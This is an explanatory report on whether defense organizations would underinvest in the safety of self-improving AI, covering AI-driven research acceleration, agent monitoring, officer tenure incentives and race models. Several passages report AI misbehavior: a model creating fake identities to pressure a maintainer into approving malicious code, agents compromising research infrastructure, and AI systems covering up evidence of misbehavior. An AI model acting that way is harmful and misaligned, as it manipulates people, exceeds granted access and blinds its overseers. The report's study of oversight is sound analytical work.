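# Would national security organizations underinvest in the safety of self-improving AI?

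## What would it mean to underinvest in the safety of self-improving AI?

Self-improving AI is AI that does a growing share of the research and engineering that produces its successors. Leading AI companies already use AI this way. National security organizations (armed services, defense ministries, intelligence agencies and the government laboratories that serve them) may eventually build such systems or depend on ones that companies build. There is little direct evidence on whether they would spend enough to keep the technology safe. The indirect evidence comes from how they have handled earlier technical hazards, especially nuclear weapons. Most of it is American, because the American record is the most open.

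Whether a safety budget is too small depends on what the money would buy and what the budget is compared with. Both depend on how far self-improvement has gone.

### How much of AI research AI now does

Research on a large AI model runs in a loop. People decide what to try, design an experiment, write the code, run it and analyze the result, then decide what to try next. Self-improvement begins when AI takes over some of these steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the most extreme form, recursive self-improvement, as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added that "we are not there yet". By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, while its staff still chose which problems mattered and which results to trust. Anthropic concedes that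 lines of code are a poor measure of speed because they don't account for quality.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside estimate of how much AI development at Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

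Much of the public case rests on an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analytic choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

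OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes estimates of how often its AI agents, programs that do multi-step work on their own, finish research tasks with no human help. In October 2026 they finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still regards humans as central to the work. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the agents' running time at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human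 labor, and gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

Anthropic's own measure shows the steepest change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that companies track how much AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but ran none of it entirely on its own, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These figures call for some caution because Claude did the grading. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how much AI had contributed to each kind of task, and had a separate instance of Claude assign the level.

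### What the safety work consists of

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. A flaw in most software doesn't spread to other programs, but a self-improving system writes code and runs training for the next model, so it could in principle pass an unwanted aim to its successors with fewer people watching.

The obvious defense is to test a model in situations where cheating or deception would help it reach a goal. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reported that in one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Such tests can reveal bad behavior but cannot establish that none remains, so developers also monitor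 their agents at work.

IT之家 reports that an automated system at Anthropic checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week, of which people review some 50, or about one in 2,000. Reviewers' time is scarce, and more of it is needed as AI does more work. A monitoring budget that was adequate in February could therefore have become too small by August even if nobody had cut it.

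Developers must also protect the model itself. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the file gets the model's abilities without the developer's monitoring. A saboteur could tamper with the training data or the code.

The last part of the work is the ability to pause development or return to an earlier state, which OpenAI had to use in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it imposed further security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by another 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved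 to other models, which took up about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model therefore left few machines idle, so a pause of this kind wastes less computing power than it might seem to, but it also stops less of the work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

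People who discuss these measures often use "safety" for all of them, which causes confusion in a defense setting. Safety means that a system does no unintended harm, security means that nobody steals or sabotages it, and reliability means that it does its job each time. A model on a classified network behind armed guards may be very secure and still misaligned. A reliable model may complete every task its operators set while using methods they would have forbidden had they known. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk and loss of control as separate dangers, both of which automated research could amplify.

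Security and AI safety do overlap. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior. In this case, the possible saboteur is the AI system itself. An assessment of spending still has to separate the two, because defense organizations spend heavily on guards, clearances and encryption in any case. Anyone who counts that money as AI safety spending will conclude that these organizations invest generously in safety, even if they have never tested an AI system for misalignment.

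### Too little by what benchmark?

Underinvestment means devoting less money, time or authority to safety than a stated benchmark requires. Three benchmarks are common, and they lead to different conclusions about whether an organization is underinvesting.

The social benchmark is the level of safety spending that would be best for everyone the system could affect. Let *s* be safety spending, *p(s)* the chance of a serious accident at that level of spending, and *H* the harm to everyone if it happens. Spending is at the best level when the last dollar averts one dollar of expected harm, or −*p′(s)*·*H* = 1. This benchmark matters most but is the hardest to apply, because nobody has good estimates of *p* or *H* for self-improving AI.

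The private benchmark is what a commercial laboratory would spend on the same work. A company that considers only its own losses bears part of the harm, *h*, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its operations. It stops increasing safety spending when another dollar would reduce its expected losses by only a dollar, or −*p′(s)*·*h* = 1. If each extra dollar buys less safety than the last, the company stops at a lower level of spending than society would choose, so matching a private laboratory is a low standard. A public agency has a formal duty to count all of the harm to society, *H*, but its officers may act on less of it because their postings are short.

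Few figures are available for the private benchmark. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026. This figure covers one company for one week. Anthropic also notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models does, so the share understates the effort by an unknown amount. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

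The remaining benchmark is an organization's own rules. It is the easiest to audit, but the result depends heavily on who does the measuring. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for how much AI accelerates research. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned of the gap between the two versions because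 the company had let an outsider read the private one. In a classified program, cleared inspectors might find a similar gap, but the public would probably not hear of it.

Suppose a defense laboratory spends $30 million of a $500 million AI program on safety, or 6%. Its regulations require 5%, so it complies. A private laboratory running the same program would also spend $30 million, so it matches the market. But spending another $20 million would lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by one in a thousand, averting $50 million in expected harm. The laboratory therefore underinvests by the social benchmark. If the regulatory minimum rose to 8%, it would also fall short of its own rules, even though the danger hadn't changed.

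Investment in safety also includes authority as well as money. A well-funded safety office that cannot delay a training run or a deployment has less effect than a small one that can.

### What is different about a security organization

People responsible for nuclear weapons face what specialists call the always/never demand, which is that a weapon must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Both requirements are reasonable, but every safeguard that makes one kind of error less likely risks making the other more likely. A coded lock, for example, keeps a thief from using a warhead, but if someone loses the code or the lock jams, the warhead may also fail when a president has ordered its use.

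A military AI system would face the same demand. "Always" would mean that it is available and effective when a commander needs it. "Never" would cover theft and unauthorized use, as it does for a warhead, but also failures specific to AI, such as acting beyond its orders or shaping its successor in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's two-week pause put "never" ahead of "always". A company can accept a delay like that, but a military service that believes it is a few months ahead of or behind an adversary may find it much harder to do so.

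How much an organization can do about the safety of self-improving AI depends on whether it builds, buys or uses the system. A builder trains models in its own laboratories, controls every stage and is responsible for the full range of safety work. A buyer contracts for a company's model and influences safety mainly through the contract, which can specify what evidence the seller must hand over, whether the government may inspect the training, and who may halt an update. A buyer's underinvestment may not show up in its budget, because it may consist of failing to ask for one of these terms. A user, such as an intelligence analyst or a headquarters staff, works with a system that someone else selected and can do little beyond training its people, limiting what the system may access, and keeping a way to switch it off.

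An overseer tests or approves systems that others build, as the UK AI Security Institute does on the civilian side. It most needs skilled staff with access. METR's study at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, which is tiny compared with any defense program, and much of its value came from the company's willingness to open its records. One organization can hold several of these roles at once. A defense ministry that buys a model, uses it and also certifies its safety has an interest in finding it safe.

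### Is the risk still slow?

A slow-arriving risk is a technical hazard whose harm is likely to fall after the people who could prevent it have left their posts. Whether a risk is slow in this sense depends on how long people stay in their posts as well as on the hazard. An officer who takes over a program in December 2026 and stays for two years will still be there in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a faster projection by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year.

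Extrapolating from six months of steep growth is risky. OpenAI notes about its own figures that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace. Anthropic says the trend could stall if models lack research judgment or if chips and electricity run short, though it thinks this is unlikely. But some recent forecasts by informed people have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

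The harm may also come later than the capability. An agency might buy a model in 2028, give it more authority each year, and discover a misaligned aim only when the system has enough access to act on it. Nobody can predict when that would happen, so an officer can still reasonably expect a successor to face it. The people making budgets may therefore still treat the risk as distant, even while the technology advances quickly.

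That combination leaves less room to correct mistakes late than a hazard that is slow in both respects. If METR's central estimate holds, AI would progress about as much during a three-year posting as it would have in six years at the earlier pace, at least on well-specified tasks. Safer warhead designs took about two decades to spread through the American stockpile, but the weapons they were meant to replace changed little for most of that time. An AI safeguard that took even three years to field might be applied to a system several generations newer than the one its designers had studied.

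## Why might a defense organization neglect a slow technical risk?

A defense organization can neglect a slow-arriving risk even if everyone in it is competent and well-meaning, because the people who decide on a safeguard pay for it now, while most of the benefit goes to their successors.

### The officer's calculation

Suppose an officer can order a fix that reduces readiness, the ability of forces to carry out their missions today, by 10 units. Without the fix, there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that reduces readiness by 100 units. Over 20 years, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so the expected loss is 33 units and the fix is well worth ordering. But the officer leaves after two years. The chance of an accident in that time is about 4%, for an expected loss of 4 units, so an officer who counts only those two years declines the fix. If the chance of an accident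 were 10% a year, the two-year chance would be 19% and the same officer would order the fix.

More generally, let *p* be the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the loss, *c* the cost of the fix, *T* the number of years the decision-maker counts, and *a* the share of the loss that falls on the decision-maker's own organization. The fix looks worthwhile when

*a* · *L* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*] > *c*.

With the numbers above and *a* = 1, a hazard of 2% a year justifies the fix for an officer only if the tour lasts at least about 5.2 years. On a two-year tour, the hazard has to exceed about 5% a year. Short tours and budget cycles reduce *T*, and harm to outsiders reduces *a*. Secrecy can lead officials to underestimate *p*, and promotion rules and readiness targets further penalize the person who orders the fix.

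AI may be fairly harmless for a while and then become dangerous, so a constant hazard describes it poorly. Suppose the hazard is zero for three years and 20% a year after that, and each officer serves two years. The first officer faces no risk and buys nothing. The second serves in years three and four, faces a 20% chance of an accident in year four, and buys the fix. If the fix works immediately, the first officer's inaction has done no harm.

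The outcome is much worse if the fix takes three years to develop. The first officer would have to start immediately to have it ready in time. If the second officer started the work, the fix would be ready at the end of year five, a year after that officer had left. Every later officer would face a 36% chance of an accident during a two-year tour and still have no selfish reason to begin, because the fix would come too late to help them.

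Rapid progress in AI could therefore make neglect less or more likely, because it brings the danger within a single posting but leaves less time to develop a safeguard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an illustrative scenario in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. In the milder version, the total chance of catastrophe is 25%, so an officer who left after 15 months would face a chance of about 7%, while one who stayed to the end would face the full 25%. At the prices in the example, only the officer who stayed would buy the fix.

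Gan also assumes that knowledge from safety research accumulates. A year of research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Research done early, while the danger is still small, therefore keeps reducing the hazard later, but it is also the work whose benefits an officer on a short tour is least likely to see.

### How long people stay in their jobs

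American officers move often. *Air Force Assignment Durations* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that Air Force officers of every grade averaged less than three years at a base over fiscal years 2002–2025, even though Pentagon policy sets a three-year minimum within the continental United States. Air Force personnel staff cautioned that the service allowed shorter postings earlier in that period, which may lower the averages. But officers can also change jobs without changing bases, so their time in a job may be even shorter. Across the armed services, people usually move every 18 to 36 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Eyes Fewer PCS Moves for Troops to Cut Costs* (2025).

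Program managers, who run the development and purchase of weapons, have more say over design than most officers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that managers of 39 major programs stayed about 17 months on average, according to Government Executive's *Defense acquisition chief requires program managers to sign tenure agreements* (2008). In 2013, Mark Arena and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, found a much higher average of 33.7 months across 370 completed terms in 136 programs between 1997 and 2011. Their figure is the better guide to how long a manager eventually stays, because their sample was larger and left out managers still in the job, whose unfinished terms would have lowered the average. A 2% yearly hazard comes to about 3% over 17 months and between 5% and 6% over 33.7 months, and the manager in the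 example declines the fix in both cases.

Senior officials also turn over quickly. A GAO official told Congress that undersecretaries in charge of acquisition had stayed an average of 20 months since 1987, while programs took 10 to 15 years to reach production (Nextgov, *Official: Short tenures hurt DOD acquisition*, 2009). GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) says that major programs still expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. At RAND's average tenure, a program would have about four managers in that time.

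Short tenure affects officers' expertise as well as their incentives. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023) assumes that an officer enters acquisition in the eighth year of service, spends half of each working year on it and needs 10,000 hours to become proficient. That officer would become proficient about two years before retirement eligibility. The 10,000-hour figure is only a rule of thumb, but an officer still learning the job is less likely to notice a hazard that has not yet caused an accident.

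The Pentagon has known about this for decades and has repeatedly told program managers to stay longer. RAND found no apparent means of enforcing the rule and noted that long tenure conflicts with what officers must do to win promotion. *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that airmen expect to need frequent moves to advance. In 2025, General Eric Smith, the head of the Marine Corps, asked why Marines move every three years and answered, "Because that's what we do" (*Fewer PCS Moves Could Reduce Stress, But 'Devil's in the Details'*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

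Two recent reforms could lengthen tours. The Department of Defense's *Permanent Change of Station Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes* (2025) acknowledges that frequent moves can disrupt "long-term talent management", and the department plans to halve the budget for discretionary moves by fiscal 2030. A November 2025 directive requires program managers to serve at least four years, with two-year extensions, according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. In the example, the chance of an accident is 7.8% with a four-year term, still too low to justify the fix, and 11.4% with a six-year term, which is high enough. The extensions may therefore matter more than the new minimum.

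### What budgets and promotions reward

Congress appropriates most defense money one year at a time, and the Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead. In the example, a planner who looks one year ahead sees an expected loss of 2 units. Over five years, the expected loss is 9.6 units, slightly less than the fix would cost. Officials can count losses beyond the fifth year, but those losses don't appear in the plan that has to balance. It is hard to say how often this has stopped a safety project, since unfunded projects leave few records.

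The annual deadline also favors large contracts that officials can sign soon. GAO found that the Pentagon has an incentive to commit funds quickly so that it does not lose them to another program, and that it often measures success by money spent. But AI safety work is short of skilled people and access to the system, which are harder to buy quickly. A defense organization could therefore have plenty of money and still underinvest in safety by the social benchmark.

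Promotion and pay also favor visible output. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the November 2025 directive ties program managers' incentive pay to delivery timelines, competition and mission outcomes, and managers can lose their jobs over chronic delays. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises program leaders the authority to "deliver on time and under budget". A safeguard that causes a three-month delay counts against the manager who ordered it, while nobody may ever know if it prevents an accident ten years later. "Mission outcomes" could include safety, but only if the services define and measure them that way.

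Defense organizations have good reasons to reward on-time delivery. Pentagon programs run very late, and GAO points out that every month of delay leaves troops relying on older and less capable equipment. But a manager can often meet a deadline by leaving out tests, and the resulting harm may not appear for years.

Readiness targets also give commanders a reason to neglect slow risks. A commander can count the ships, aircraft and crews available this month, but has no comparable measure of how much the risk of accidents has fallen. According to GAO, delays in new ships have led the Navy to use its existing ones longer and harder, often deferring planned maintenance, and it may have to spend billions later to extend their lives. Deferring the work may sometimes have been right because the Navy had missions to cover, but it kept ships available at the time by leaving the cost to later commanders.

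### Harm to others and secrecy

Longer tours would not solve the problem if most of the harm fell outside the organization. Suppose a defense ministry bears only a quarter of the 100-unit loss. Over 20 years, the total expected loss is 33 units, but the ministry's share is only about 8, so even an official who stayed for all 20 years would decline a fix that costs 10.

Self-improving AI could cause large-scale harm outside the country that develops it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state too. A defense ministry has a duty to protect its own citizens but not foreigners, so it may neglect the danger to other states.

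Secrecy works differently because it affects what decision-makers believe. In the example, the two-year officer would buy the fix if a critic persuaded officials that the yearly hazard was 10% rather than 2%. On a classified program, the critic may never see the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing toward advanced AI would encourage secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. Reviewers with security clearances can provide some of the missing criticism, but there are fewer of them than outside critics, and their careers may depend on the organization they are reviewing.

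But secrecy also keeps dangerous models away from thieves. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore rate a US national AI project as low in the risk of misuse but high in the risk of losing control. These ratings are their own judgment, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt. They also ask how such a project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous, which a program that keeps its critics out would have to work out with its own staff.

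### Races between rivals

All of these mechanisms would operate even if a country had no rivals. Models that leave out bureaucracy help show what competition adds.

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

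In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*·*e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε·*s*·*e*/μ. It also takes on an expected loss of ε/*n*, from the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*e*·*n*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. Each team takes more risk when there are more teams, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

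The other two cases let each team know its own capability, or let every team know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is very little if the two are close. Reducing enmity helps a great deal. With five teams that know nothing about capability, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. As an exception to the general pattern, adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know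 only their own strength, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

Part of an intelligence agency's job is to find out how far along rivals are, and in this model that knowledge would push two hostile states toward the riskiest row of the table. But the teams in the model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Hidden progress makes restraint harder in that model, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states, finds that they compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. The value of intelligence about a rival's AI program therefore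 depends on how close the race is and on whether either side can respond by slowing down.

Several later papers model the trade-off between safety and performance in more detail. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a state that is behind cuts corners when it is both highly hostile to the leader and close to catching up. Better safety technology may not help as much as expected, because states can respond by deploying riskier systems sooner. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether additional computing power improves safety or performance faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed and raises the risk.

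Fudenberg and Koh also show that danger can lead rivals to hold back. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high levels, restraint is the only equilibrium. The players in the model are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But for restraint to work, both sides have to believe the danger is high.

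In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to cover ground that would take 69 months under a common rule. The race has two causes in the model: the laboratories compete for first place, and each ignores the harm it does to the others. Removing only the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe. That share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes, and averaging over both orders lowers it to 65%. The share also partly reflects an assumption. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research, and little else in the model could explain such a fast pace.

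Experimental evidence is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step. An unsafe move advanced them by one and a half but raised their chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Their exploratory analysis suggests that players responded to each other instead. They made more unsafe moves after a rival had done so, and also tended to when they were behind, although the evidence for the second pattern is weaker. Individuals playing a short game for themselves are very different from a defense ministry. If officials behave similarly, though, a warning that an accident would be very damaging may slow them less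 than news that a rival has slowed down.

### Telling rivalry from bureaucracy

Most of these models treat each state or company as a single decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which finds that self-interest can lead two states to favor a moratorium, acknowledges that real policy comes from many people within each country. The laboratories in Gan's model discount the future by only 0.25% a month, whereas an officer on a two-year tour has, on average, about a 4% chance of leaving each month.

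Both explanations fit the inequality for the officer's decision. Bureaucracy reduces the expected loss that the officer counts from 33 units to 4, which is less than the fix's cost of 10. Rivalry raises the cost instead. If installing the fix means losing ground to an adversary, the true cost may be 40 units, and even a patient official who counts all 20 years, and so the full loss of 33, would turn it down.

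The explanations therefore predict different things. Rivalry should make safety worse when an adversary is close and better when tension eases, and it should mostly affect safeguards that reduce speed or performance. Rivalry cannot easily explain the neglect of a cheap safeguard that does neither. If a fix costs 5 units and slows nothing, a patient official buys it, but the two-year officer still declines because the expected loss during those two years is only 4. Neglect of cheap fixes, or neglect that continues for years after a rival has fallen behind, suggests that bureaucracy is the cause.

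A race between governments and the incentives within an organization call for different remedies. Longer tours of duty and an independent safety office would do little about a race if both governments were convinced they had to win it. A program manager who loses pay over a delay would still have reason to avoid one if the governments reached an agreement.

Short horizons and competition with a rival reinforce each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a future one, so an official with a short horizon will feel the threat of defeat more strongly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race shortens the time available for safety research and draws people away from it. A rival also gives officials a respectable reason for neglecting safety, which they might have done anyway. Their behavior when the rival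 is far behind is therefore better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give.

### Do defense organizations take a longer view than this?

One reply is that militaries plan over decades. The Air Force is still flying tankers that are 40 or 50 years old, and an organization that keeps equipment that long has to live with the equipment's flaws. Officers also care about their service, their reputations and the people who come after them. In the original example, an officer would buy the fix even if they gave losses after the tour only slightly more than a fifth of the weight they gave losses during it. Short tours are therefore a reason to expect neglect in some decisions, particularly expensive ones with distant benefits, but they don't prove that officers will neglect safety in general. An officer willing to act for a successor's benefit still needs to know about the hazard and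 have the authority to spend money on it.

Defense organizations suffer directly when their weapons don't work, which gives them a strong reason to test for reliability. That incentive is weaker when the buyer and the user are different people. According to GAO, the Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that fell short of what soldiers needed and will now go into storage. A reliable AI system can also be misaligned, and a commander whose system performs well in every exercise has no obvious reason to pay for a search for hidden aims, especially if most of the harm would come later or fall on someone else.

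Finally, a defense ministry has the advantage of having no quarterly profits to protect, but this advantage depends on the ministry being cautious. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if the players count losses to society as well as their own, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some conditions. A ministry that values its lead over an adversary above all else is competing for that lead instead of for profit. Freedom from quarterly earnings also doesn't give its leaders longer horizons of their own. RAND's *Managing General and Flag Officers* reports a defense secretary's concern that generals and admirals spend less time in each job than their private-sector counterparts. The services objected that keeping them longer would slow promotions for everyone below.

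## What do theories of military innovation predict about safety features?

Short tours and yearly budgets discourage long-term investments, but armed services sometimes make them anyway. The US Navy took about 25 years to turn carrier aviation into an established way of fighting. Political scientists disagree about who brings about such changes, and their answers suggest different ways a safety feature might get into a weapon.

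Adam Grissom's 2006 survey sorted research on military innovation into four schools, as summarized in *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017). The schools trace innovation to civilian pressure, rivalry between services, competition between branches within a service, or military culture. Barry Posen's work is the foundation of the civilian-pressure school, and Stephen Rosen's is the best-known account of competition within a service. Michael Horowitz, Scott Sagan and Peter Feaver wrote on related subjects. Only Sagan wrote mainly about safety, so most of the predictions below are inferences from theories that were developed for other purposes.

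### Civilian pressure and military careers

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), studied how Britain, France and Germany prepared for war between 1918 and 1939. He argues that a military left to itself tends to stagnate. According to Suzanne Nielsen's *An Army Transformed* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2010), Posen thinks this happens because most members have a stake in how their organization distributes power, and because change adds to the uncertainty that armed services work hard to reduce. Innovation therefore usually requires civilians with power over the service, often with help from a maverick officer inside it.

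Peacetime makes resistance easier. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* point out that most militaries go years without a reliable test of what they can do. An officer who proposes a new method can't prove that it will work in war. Someone who proposes a safety device likewise can't prove that it won't fail at the moment of use.

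The American intercontinental missile fits Posen's account. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay ranked it sixth among Air Force weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. As Sagan recounts in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book with Kenneth Waltz, the Air Force funded the intercontinental missile adequately only after an advisory committee urged making it a national priority and civilian officials threatened to create a separate agency to run it. If safety features follow the same pattern, national security organizations will delay them until a civilian leader takes an interest, and will move faster when threatened with losing the work to another organization.

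Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) disputes much of this. Rosen thinks civilians can speed up an innovation that officers have already begun but can rarely create one, because they don't control promotions. When President Kennedy pressed the Army to take up counterinsurgency, it formally complied but resisted in practice. Rosen thinks mavericks such as Billy Mitchell, who won publicity for airpower, can even do harm because they tend to harden a service's resistance. Posen credits civilian intervention in the 1930s for British air defense, but Rosen replies that the Royal Air Force had already built the command and warning organization that made radar easy to absorb.

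In Rosen's account, respected senior officers notice that the conditions of war are changing and work out a new "theory of victory", an idea of how the service will win under those conditions. They turn it into specific tasks and then create a career path so that officers who specialize in those tasks can reach high rank. This is slow, partly because the specialists need time to rise. By the dates Nielsen gives, Rosen's successful peacetime cases took 21 to 35 years: amphibious warfare (1905–40), carrier aviation (1918–43) and helicopter mobility (1944–65).

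A safety feature would need a similar sponsor, and officers would have to believe that working on it would help their careers. Few services have arranged this, although the US Navy did in Naval Reactors, its nuclear propulsion program. Vandergriff's *Revamping the Military Promotion and Personnel System* describes a May 2026 Pentagon memo that set up a team to design a new evaluation for colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion to one-star rank. If Rosen is right, giving officers credit in that evaluation for catching dangerous faults could matter more than another order to take safety seriously.

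### Rivalry, cost and imitation

Owen Coté's MIT thesis, *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (1996), concludes that civilian leaders can also produce innovation by using competition between the services. It compares two of the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. Polaris, which grew out of competition with the Air Force, changed nuclear doctrine. Trident II came out of a period of cooperation, when the Navy treated it as a complement to land-based missiles, and doctrine stayed the same. Huntington's *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* (1961) had already questioned the common view that such competition undermines central control.

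A service might therefore promote a safety feature that makes its weapons look better than a rival service's, but it gains no such advantage from a feature that every service must install. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also predict that innovations that cross service boundaries will be especially difficult. When General William DePuy was rewriting Army doctrine in the 1970s, he decided that changing the Army was hard enough and more or less agreed to leave the Air Force's part of the battlefield to the Air Force. A safeguard for AI that runs on shared networks would probably lead to a similar bargain.

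In *The diffusion of military power*, Horowitz focuses more on whether an organization can absorb an innovation than on who wants it. He argues that adoption depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the organization has to change to use it. He calls the capacity to make such changes organizational capital. States that cannot or will not adopt an innovation may try to counter it, find allies or move toward neutrality.

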